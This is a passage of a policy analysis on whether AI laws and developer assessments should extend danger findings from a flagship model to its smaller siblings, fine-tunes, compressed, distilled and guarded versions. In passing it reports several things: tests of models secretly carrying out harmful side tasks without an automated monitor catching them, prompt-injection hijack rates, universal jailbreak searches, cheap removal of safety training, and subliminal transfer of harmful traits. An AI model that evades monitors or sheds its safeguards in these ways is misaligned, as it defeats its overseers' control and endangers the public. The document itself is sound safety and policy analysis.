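OpenAI did not run every test on every model. To test whether the family reached Critical in cybersecurity, it ran Sol for days at a time on widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found credible memory-safety flaws but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI applied that result to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and had scored lower on tests such as capture-the-flag. It also ruled out Critical in biology for all three models, citing biological design tests in which Sol scored 7.6% on predicting which proteins bind, against a threshold of 30%, and 13.7% on designing DNA sequences, against a threshold of 90%.

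If the strongest model in a family can't do something, the weaker ones probably can't either. But officials learn little about the weaker models from finding that the strongest one can do it. A restriction usually starts from a finding that the strongest model is dangerous, so someone has to test the others separately.

Even in the direction that works, the inference has two weaknesses. OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might draw out more ability. Siblings also don't always rank in order of size. Terra beat Sol on the test of tacit laboratory knowledge when refusals counted as correct, and Anthropic found that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 outdid two much stronger Claude models at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. In both cases the smaller model won on one narrow task, so the exceptions don't overturn the general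 pattern, but a drafter shouldn't assume it always holds.

OpenAI's safeguards also differed within the family. For Sol and Terra, it added classifiers that monitor the model's internal calculations and pause an answer that may be turning harmful. Luna lacks these classifiers but has the other automated checks on conversations. Refusal training worked almost equally well in all three models, which responded safely to between 94% and 95% of the most severe biology requests in OpenAI's tests. The company evidently judged that Luna needed less protection than the other two despite having the same rating, a difference that an official relying on the rating alone would miss.

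### Small Claude models, one year apart

Anthropic reached the opposite result in October 2025, when it released Claude Haiku 4.5 under AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier of protections than the Level 3 it had applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier. The company had to judge whether Haiku 4.5 could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological weapons.

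Because Haiku 4.5 was a smaller class of model, Anthropic looked only for enough evidence to rule out the need for Level 3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes automated tests, without the trials on human participants or the expert attacks that the company uses for stronger models. Government testers did not examine the model before release either. Anthropic mainly compared it with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model already on Level 2. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.32 on a virology test, against Sonnet 4's 0.36. It did better than Sonnet 4 on one long virology task (0.76 against 0.60) and far worse on another (0.17 against 0.58). Anthropic concluded that the results as a whole ruled out the need for Level 3.

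Another developer might have made that judgement differently. The virology test appears to be the same one that OpenAI includes in its set of four, with a threshold of 31%. Haiku 4.5 would have narrowly passed that threshold, though the two companies may run the test differently and neither bases a rating on a single score.

A year later the gap had closed. Anthropic (2026) treats both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its current threshold for significantly helping someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. On four automated tests related to that threshold, Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or exceeded Claude Sonnet 5 but scored below Claude Opus 5. Anthropic again used only automated tests for the small model, but this time it applied the stronger protections based on the results.

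Claude Sonnet 5.5 shares one danger almost fully with Claude Opus 5.5, the larger model of its generation, and another much less. The two models scored close to each other on three automated tests of help with known weapons. But Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is well below Opus 5.5 in its ability to help develop new weapons, because it struggles with long, open-ended research. Anthropic therefore gave Sonnet 5.5 the safeguards it had used for Opus 5, which are narrower than those on Opus 5.5. There would be good reason for a restriction aimed at known weapons to cover both models, but one aimed at new weapons might reasonably cover only Opus 5.5.

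A developer can also improve a model's general ability without improving its dangerous skills to the same degree. Anthropic says that it did not optimise Sonnet 5 for cybersecurity and that the model is significantly less capable at it than Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 has safeguards similar to those of the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8. thezvi's review *Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5, a larger model, as matching Fable 5 on many practical tasks but weaker in offensive cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. General benchmark scores are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model shares a particular danger.

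Related models can also differ in dangers other than misuse. Anthropic tests whether its models can carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching them. On one such test, with the model's written reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. But Haiku 5.5 was easier to hijack. Attackers who planted instructions in the material it was reading succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases, compared with 1.0% for Opus 5.5. The case for exempting Haiku 5.5 is therefore stronger under a rule against models that might sabotage their users' work than under a rule against models that outsiders can take over.

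### How Google rates its Flash models

Google DeepMind has rated its smaller Gemini models in three different ways within about a year. Its framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protections, and lower alert thresholds as warnings. According to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, the company relied on tests of the larger Gemini 3 Pro to assess Flash. Pro had reached no critical level and Flash was less capable, so the company considered Flash unlikely to reach one.

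Google DeepMind tested a later small model directly. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but no critical level. Some of the experts who tested it for weapons help obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. The average results were modest, though, and the model gave some details only when an expert steered it towards them. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place.

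A month later the company again skipped the full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) carries over the rating of Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the grounds that the new version had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas. This is reasonable for a single step between similar models, but it would become risky if a developer repeated it for several versions. Each could be slightly stronger than the one before, and the last might be much stronger than the one tested. The new version's safeguards had also changed a little, and its rate of unsafe answers in automated non-English tests was 5.4 percentage points higher.

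The 2026 ratings don't support a general conclusion about small models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's smallest current models were rated above their developers' thresholds for help with known biological weapons, while Google's was rated below its own. The companies define those thresholds differently, so the ratings don't show that Gemini 3.7 Flash is safer than Luna or Haiku 5.5.

### How soon small models catch up

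A smaller model's successor may have dangerous abilities that only the flagship has today. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that the model matched Sonnet 4's coding performance five months after Sonnet 4's release, at a third of the cost. OpenAI's Luna outscored GPT-5.4, the main model from two versions earlier, on capture-the-flag challenges. Gemini 3.7 Flash was better than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro at recognising its own situation, such as when it was being tested.

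Dangerous skills may reach smaller models more slowly than general ones. Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4 in coding but solved only 15 of 32 professional-level hacking challenges, while Sonnet 4 solved 22. In biology, Anthropic first applied Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and a Haiku model reached the similar CB-1 threshold 17 months later. Part of that gap reflects when Anthropic chose to release a new Haiku, so the delay in capability could be shorter.

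The research group Epoch AI measured a related delay in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025). It compared the best models overall with the best open-weight models that fit on a single high-end gaming chip, and estimated that the smaller models trailed by roughly six to twelve months. Epoch AI used general benchmarks, so its estimate is better evidence about ordinary ability than about weapons or hacking. But even if the delay were a year and a half, a restriction that rightly exempts the current small models, by name or by size, could let through a dangerous one within a generation or two.

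### Fine-tunes keep the abilities and may lose the safeguards

A fine-tuned model starts with everything its parent learned, and light fine-tuning involves too little training to teach it much more. Training the invented family's legal fine-tune on contracts would neither improve nor erase the hacking skill it inherited from the flagship.

A model loses its refusals more easily than its abilities. Refusal training teaches a model when to withhold abilities, and developers add it late, with far less training than went into the abilities. A comparably small amount of further training can therefore weaken it. Anthropic's tests of Haiku 4.5 show that the underlying abilities depend little on refusals. The company tested several versions trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the released model's scores on dangerous capabilities were not significantly different from the highest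 scores the company recorded.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews several experiments in which AI models lost their safeguards. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken a model's safeguards, so a well-meaning firm might do so by accident. A third removed protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, where the developer could at least detect the misuse and withdraw access.

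Toh and Jain conclude that evaluating a base model reveals little about its derivatives. That is right about safeguards but too sweeping about capabilities. If a developer has tested a model with its refusals removed, the result is a good first estimate of what a lightly fine-tuned copy can do, because the copy has nearly the same knowledge. The estimate fails if the developer tested the model only with its refusals in place, or if someone gives the copy a lot of specialised training.

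OpenAI tried to measure that second possibility before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but they did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do.

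The study is strong evidence about gpt-oss, because the researchers who tried to make it dangerous had expertise and computing power that few attackers could match. It is weaker evidence about fine-tunes of a restricted flagship, because the researchers started with a model below the danger threshold and failed to raise it above. Someone who fine-tunes a model already above that threshold doesn't need to add any dangerous capability.

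*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, also suggests that missing knowledge is hard to add with limited further training. The researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of the text they used to train models from scratch. Even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, the filtered models resisted acquiring the knowledge far better than models that relied on safeguards added after training. The models had about seven billion weights, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones. Still, it suggests that a fine-tune of a model that never learned a dangerous subject should be treated differently from a fine-tune of one that learned the subject and then learned to refuse.

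Heavy fine-tunes are much less predictable. The one in the invented family added 40% to the flagship's original computation, enough to teach the model a great deal. Successive Gemini versions give some idea of the possible gains. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3.7 Flash is "based on" Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it scored 65.3% on a test of long software-engineering tasks, up from 48.6% for the older version. The company doesn't say how much computation it added, or whether it resumed training from the older weights. If it did, the example shows that further training by a skilled developer can add substantial capability, and that a regulator would need to test the resulting model again.

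### Compressed copies and distilled copies

Compression is the closest thing to copying a model. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on quantised versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Storing numbers in one 8-bit format caused essentially no loss of accuracy, and another reduced accuracy by 1% to 3%. Rounding the weights to 4 bits worked better than the researchers had expected and came close to the 8-bit results.

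Those tests measured general abilities such as reasoning and coding. There are few published measurements of weapons-related or hacking ability before and after compression, so we can only infer that compressed copies keep these abilities too. The inference is fairly safe, because quantisation rounds all the weights regardless of subject, and there is no obvious reason it would damage hazardous knowledge much more than other knowledge. A compressed copy of a dangerous flagship is therefore probably dangerous too.

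Distillation is more selective because the new model tends to learn the abilities that the stronger model's answers display. Training it on millions of a flagship's customer-service conversations passes on little of the flagship's skill at finding vulnerabilities, but training it on the flagship's worked solutions to hacking challenges may pass on much more.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) supports this with an experiment on models trained to suppress an unwanted ability. The ability was still latent, and a little further training could bring it back. When the researchers trained a fresh model on a suppressed model's outputs, it learned the wanted behaviour without most of the latent ability. A distilled copy can therefore be safer than a fine-tune of the same parent, provided that the developer started from fresh weights and the parent's answers did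 not display the dangerous skill.

The provision about fresh weights matters because of subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. This training raised the rate at which the student named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

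A simplified version of their proof shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that the student has the original weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change, d. Training the student to imitate the teacher on some input moves the student's weights by a small step, s. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on that input respond to small changes in its weights. To a first approximation, the outputs of the two models differ by Jd, and the training step is s = ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Then:

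s · d = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's direction, whatever the input is about. The argument would not apply if the student started from unrelated weights, because the same change d would have no particular meaning for them.

The language-model experiments transferred preferences and tendencies, which are much simpler than the ability to plan a cyberattack. The researchers did transfer a skill between small image-recognition networks. A student that never trained on pictures of digits learned to classify more than half of them correctly by imitating other outputs of a teacher with the same starting weights. Nobody has shown that a language model can acquire expert hacking skill by training on unrelated numbers. For now, the finding is a reason to check for hidden harmful tendencies when a copy shares both a starting point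 and training data with a suspect model, but it is only weak evidence that every distilled sibling has the flagship's most dangerous abilities.

### Guarded versions depend on the safeguards and on who holds the weights

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, the same arrangement Anthropic used for their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 is therefore safer than Mythos 5.1 only to the extent that its safeguards work.

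OpenAI measured how much an attacker would gain by defeating such protections. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test under the best jailbreak the search found and 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards running, the same attack at first succeeded 10% of the time, and it no longer succeeded after OpenAI made further changes.

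That zero applies to one attack. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards, with more information about them than a real attacker would have. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's offensive abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Testers of the original Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak before its launch, so guarded versions may not all be equally weak.

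OpenAI's main counterargument is that a serious attack takes many steps and the safeguards can interrupt any of them. In its evaluation, the monitoring system flagged 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. If an attack needed five such exchanges and the monitor's misses were independent, the probability of getting through all five would be 0.194^5, or about 1 in 3,600. The misses aren't independent when the attacker has a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works for every request, because a trick that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again. The argument therefore works well for attackers who have to find a new trick for each request, but much less well for those with a universal jailbreak.

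After a bypass, a developer can repair a model that runs on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the outside filters. A guarded version of an open-weight model therefore restricts only the people who choose to use that version. The same would be true of a closed model if somebody stole its weights.

For officials deciding on a particular relative, the evidence supports the following starting assumptions.

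| Relative | What it tends to inherit | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling | Part of the flagship's abilities, varying by danger; often close to an earlier flagship | Good for recent models, but mostly from developers' own tests |
| Light fine-tune | Nearly all of the parent's abilities; its refusals may weaken | Strong on weakened refusals; good on limited new ability, mainly from older or smaller models |
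| Heavy fine-tune | The parent's abilities, possibly with substantial additions | Thin; each one needs its own tests |
| Compressed copy | Nearly all abilities; outside filters only if the host adds them | Strong for general ability, indirect for dangerous ability |
| Distilled copy | The abilities that the parent's answers display; possibly hidden traits if both share a starting point | Moderate for selective transfer; good for simple hidden traits, weak for complex skills |
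| Guarded version | All abilities, behind safeguards that may fail | Strong that the abilities remain; mixed on how long safeguards hold |

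## How do AI laws decide which related models count?

Legislators have mostly defined dangerous models by training compute, because a developer can estimate it in advance without testing anything. Their definitions differ in how they treat what happens after the original training run. In the European Union (EU), the treatment of a modified model depends on who changed it and how much compute the change took. California adds later training to the total, and New York first included distilled models and then dropped them. The US government's order of June 2, 2026 relies on tests of what each model can do. Most of these laws require developers to assess or report on a model but leave them free to sell it, so legislators could accept more over-inclusion than they could in a ban.

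### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Under the Act, other firms can turn a model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change must be.

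The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap by treating someone who modifies another company's model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The invented family's flagship took 3×10^26 operations to train, so the threshold is 10^26. The heavy fine-tune used 1.2×10^26, so the firm that made it becomes a provider. The legal fine-tune used 2×10^22 and would have needed more than 5,000 times as much compute to count.

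The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same text takes more computation. Under a fixed threshold, training on a billion tokens of legal text could make a firm a provider if it adapted a large model but not if it adapted a small one.

The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a firm that used 1.2×10^26 operations for the heavy fine-tune could in good faith report 0.93×10^26 and conclude that it had no new duties.

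Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original model's figure, the threshold becomes a third of the one set by law, or about 3.3×10^24 operations when the original has systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 when it doesn't. This doesn't change the result for the heavy fine-tune, which still counts, or the legal fine-tune, which still doesn't. But a fine-tune that took 5×10^24 operations would count only if its maker couldn't learn or estimate the flagship's compute. By keeping that figure secret, the flagship's developer would lower the threshold for its own customers by a factor of 30.

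Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold takes on systemic-risk duties and must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission presumes that the new model is highly capable, without requiring evidence that the modification made it more dangerous, because it reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change. For ordinary models, the new provider has fewer duties, mainly documenting the modification and the data used for it. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

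The rule's main weakness is that someone could train away the flagship's refusals with far less than 10^26 operations. The Commission could still act, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the change was significant. But a firm that consults the guidelines to find out whether it has duties will probably check only the one-third figure.

### When the developer makes the new version itself

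The one-third rule applies only to outsiders. When a provider develops its own model further, the Commission treats everything from the large training run that gave the model its general abilities onward as the same model. The flagship's guarded version and any compressed copy the developer makes therefore count as the flagship. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The broad reading also prevents a developer from avoiding its duties by renaming an old model.

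It isn't always obvious who modified a model. Many developers fine-tune models on their own servers using training data that customers submit. In such cases, the Commission says, who controls the weights may be an important factor. If the legal firm had used a service like that, its fine-tune might count as the developer's own version of the flagship. In the invented family, a separate hosting company runs the fine-tune, so it is more likely to count as an outsider's modification.

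The small sibling is the hardest case. The developer made it by distillation, which the guidelines mention as one way to develop a model, so it could count as a version of the flagship and share its systemic-risk status. But it has its own weights, so it could also count as a separate model. In that case, its 4×10^24 operations put it below the 10^25 threshold, because the guidelines don't require a provider to include the compute used to train the model it was distilled from.

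They do require it to include the compute used to generate training data that isn't public. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on one takes. If the trillion-weight flagship wrote one trillion tokens for the small sibling to learn from, that would add 2×10^12 × 10^12, or 2×10^24 operations, bringing the sibling's total to 6×10^24. With slightly more than three trillion tokens, the sibling would pass 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk would apply to it directly. This is a sensible way to count some of what a distilled model takes from its parent, although the number of tokens is weak evidence of whether they taught it anything dangerous.

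### Lighter duties for siblings that are no more dangerous

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025) allows a developer that has fully assessed one model to do less for another that is "similarly safe or safer". The assessed model, which serves as the reference, must either have been found to pose acceptable risk or have reached the market before the Code appeared, and the developer must know enough about it to make a fair comparison.

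The second model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

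The developer of a model that qualifies doesn't have to get it tested by independent outsiders, give outside researchers free access to it after release, or publish a summary of its risk report. The developer must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and give the EU's AI Office its justification for the comparison.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker applies the provision to a developer that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe, and it gives Sonnet similar protections, it can rely on the Opus assessment for Sonnet. The mid-size model in the invented family could benefit in the same way.

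This approach fits the evidence on smaller siblings well because the developer compares the models separately for each risk. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, was worse than Opus 5.5 at secretly sabotaging a task but easier for outsiders to hijack. A developer could claim lighter treatment for such a model on loss of control and still have to assess it fully for a danger that depends on hijacking. The main weakness is that the developer makes the comparison itself, using light benchmarks. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer also has six months to find another or complete the full assessment, which is a long time if the sibling is already on sale.

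The Code also prevents a developer from assessing only its best-protected product. Under the Code, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" includes the most advanced versions, variants of these with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A developer of both the flagship and its guarded version would therefore have to consider the risks of each.

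### How a provider can contest the classification

A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

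The mid-size sibling is a reasonable candidate because it is less capable than a flagship of the same generation, and the law defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models. However, the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and the sibling's 6×10^25 operations are six times that.

The Commission's position is that a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Under this approach, Anthropic could not have used Fable 5's filters to remove it from the class, but could have cited them to show that it was meeting its duties. This is reasonable for a duty to assess risks, since someone has to check that the filters keep working. Applied to a ban, it would block the sale of every version, however well guarded.

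The Commission can also designate a model individually, even if it is below the compute threshold. The provider may ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it gives new and detailed reasons, and may ask again six months after any refusal. The guidelines describe no equivalent review for a model that entered the class because of its compute and was one of the most advanced at the time. Such a model could therefore keep its status after newer ones overtake it, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

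The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the Commission to narrow the class of systemic-risk models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and they suggest a higher threshold, a faster way to contest it, or tests based on capability.

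### California counts later training, and New York dropped distillation

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If the developer of the previous-generation model, which was trained with 8×10^25 operations, trained it for another 2.1×10^25, the total would reach 1.01×10^26 and the law would apply.

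Under this way of counting, a small firm can adapt a flagship without becoming a regulated developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as covering those who trained, or began training, a frontier model. The statute also requires that they used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The legal fine-tune has a total of 3.0002×10^26 operations, but its maker contributed only 2×10^22 of them and so has no duties. The maker of the heavy fine-tune has duties because it contributed 1.2×10^26.

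The California legislature knew this would leave some dangerous models out. Its *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. The law also provides for a yearly review of its definitions, according to Goodwin (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. JD Supra reports that it also covered smaller models distilled from these if they had similar capabilities to the larger model and their own compute cost more than $5 million.

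Whether the small sibling would have met that cost condition depends on the price of renting chips. In its examples, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 5×10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, 4×10^24 operations take about 2.2 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the training would cost about $4.5 million, and the clause would not apply. At $2.50, it would cost about $5.6 million, and the clause would apply if the small sibling's capabilities were similar enough to the flagship's.

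When Hochul signed the bill, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new definition follows California's and omits both the cost threshold and the distillation clause. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

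Dropping the clause makes sense if the aim is one simple rule for both states, but it means neither state will count the small sibling, even if it learned to find software vulnerabilities from the flagship. The clause was better targeted than a rule covering every distilled model, because it required similar capabilities. But it set no numerical threshold for "similar", and a developer might have needed extensive tests to find out whether the law applied.

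### The derivatives in California's vetoed bill

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, defined related models in more detail. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written while the bill was still changing, already defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights. The final version would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tune of one of these would have counted as a separate covered model if the extra training took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

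The bill called most other related models "covered model derivatives", including unmodified copies, copies with smaller amounts of fine-tuning, copies altered in other ways, and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill therefore applied to the legal fine-tune without making the legal firm responsible for a full safety programme.

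This arrangement has an advantage over the EU's one-third rule because it covers copies that lose their safeguards through fine-tuning that uses little compute. But it also makes the original developer responsible for changes made by strangers. A developer planning to publish a model's weights would first have to make the model hard to misuse, or else keep the weights private.

Newsom objected partly because the bill left out smaller, specialised models, which he argued could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. SB 53 later used much the same compute threshold but imposed lighter duties.

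### The eight models under each definition

The table shows whether each definition places duties on a model's developer or on whoever modifies it. The New York amendment is in the same column as SB 53 because it follows California's definition.

| Model | EU systemic-risk rules | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Yes: 3×10^26 is above 10^25 | Yes: 3×10^26 is above 10^26 | Yes: covered model |
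| Guarded version | Yes: same model as the flagship | Yes: same weights | Yes: derivative |
| Compressed copy | Yes if the flagship's developer made it; an outsider added no training compute | Yes if the flagship's developer made it; an outsider trained nothing | Yes: derivative |
| Mid-size sibling | Yes: 6×10^25 is above 10^25 | No: 6×10^25 is below 10^26 | No |
| Small sibling | Unclear: 4×10^24 is below 10^25, but it may count as a version of the flagship | No: 4×10^24 is below 10^26 | No |
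| Hosted legal fine-tune | No new provider: 2×10^22 is below 10^26 | No duties for its maker: 2×10^22 is below 10^26 | Yes: derivative, since 2×10^22 is below 3×10^25 |
| Heavy fine-tune | Yes: 1.2×10^26 is above 10^26 | Yes: its maker used 1.2×10^26 | Yes: new covered model, since 1.2×10^26 is above 3×10^25 |
| Previous generation | Yes: 8×10^25 is above 10^25 | No: 8×10^25 is below 10^26 | No |

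SB 1047 would have covered exactly the five models that share the flagship's weights. The EU's rules cover more of the separately trained siblings because their threshold is ten times lower, but they place no new duties on the legal firm. None of the definitions clearly covers the small sibling, although recent small models from OpenAI and Anthropic have exceeded their developers' own thresholds for help with known biological weapons.

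### Federal rules on weights and on cyber capability

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Weights that anyone could download were exempt. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

If published weights are exempt, it is difficult to decide whether their training should count towards the total for private models built on them. Suppose the flagship were open-weight and the legal firm kept its fine-tune private. If all 3.0002×10^26 operations counted, the firm would need a licence to export its weights, although a foreign rival could download the flagship and repeat the remaining 2×10^22 operations for perhaps $22,000 of chip time. If only the new training counted, the legal fine-tune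 would need no licence, but the heavy fine-tune, with 1.2×10^26 new operations, still would. The second approach suits an export control better, because blocking the export of something already public achieves little. It would be a poor way to decide which models are safe to use, since both fine-tunes inherit the flagship's abilities.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order issued on June 2, 2026, classifies models by their cyber capabilities rather than by compute. It gave agencies until August 1 to develop classified tests of those capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily let the government determine whether a model qualifies. They may also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days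 before releasing it to other trusted partners.

Ropes & Gray (2026) call this section the order's most consequential provision for AI developers, even though it rules out mandatory licensing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight. If it does, the government could use the framework's definition of a covered model to decide which models to restrict.

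The order contains no rule for families, versions or derivatives. It refers to individual AI models and to "model(s) under development", so the most natural reading is that each model qualifies or fails on its own results. Under that reading, a finding about GPT-5.6 Sol would not automatically cover the smaller models in its family, Terra and Luna. A small model with exceptional hacking skills could qualify even if it took little computation to train. The legal fine-tune could qualify too, because it keeps the flagship's hacking skills.

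Whether the guarded version qualifies may depend on the test procedure. It should score about the same as the flagship if NSA testers switch off the outside filters, but it may score far lower with the filters on until someone finds a jailbreak. The order doesn't specify whether testers should leave them on. The tests also cover only cyber capability, so a sibling's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make it qualify.

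Testing each model addresses the danger more directly than counting operations, but it is harder for anyone outside government to apply. A firm can quickly compare its own training compute with 10^26 operations, but it cannot run a classified test, so it would have to ask the government to examine its fine-tune, and officials might not have time. Publishing the tests would let firms run them, but it would also let developers train models to score low on them.

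### Many small steps, or one cheap one

A compute threshold for modifications invites people to stay just below it. Suppose three firms modify the flagship one after another, and each adds slightly less than a third of the compute in the model it received. Every step multiplies the total by almost 4/3. After three steps it reaches:

3×10^26 × (4/3)^3 ≈ 7.1×10^26

More than half of the final model's training would have happened after the flagship was finished, yet no firm would have crossed the EU's indicative line. The guidelines don't explain how to add up successive modifications. The Commission could argue that the combined change was significant, but it would have to decide which of the three firms was responsible.

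California's method of counting closes only part of this gap. If three firms each added 9×10^25 operations to the flagship, the final model's total would be 5.7×10^26, making it a frontier model. But none of the three firms would be a frontier developer, because none used more than 10^26 operations itself.

This loophole exists, but using it is expensive. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours under the Commission's assumptions about chip speed, which would cost roughly $110 million at $2 per chip-hour. Few organisations can afford several steps of nearly that size, and a regulator could probably identify those organisations. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet its criterion and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

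Cheap modifications made in a single step are a more urgent problem than large ones split into stages to stay under a threshold of 10^26 operations. Researchers have removed an open-weight model's safety training for less than $200, using far too little computation to reach that threshold. Lowering it enough to catch such changes would also cover almost every firm that fine-tunes a model for ordinary work.

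For a small firm, systemic-risk duties could cost far more than the modification. Training the legal fine-tune would cost about $22,000 on the same assumptions. Under the Code of Practice, its maker might then need a team with specialist qualifications in each relevant danger, and at least 20 business days would be appropriate for most evaluations. Many firms would abandon their fine-tunes or go back to an unmodified model. That would be a large loss if most of the fine-tunes were harmless, and a regulator would still struggle to find the few people who were removing safeguards on purpose.

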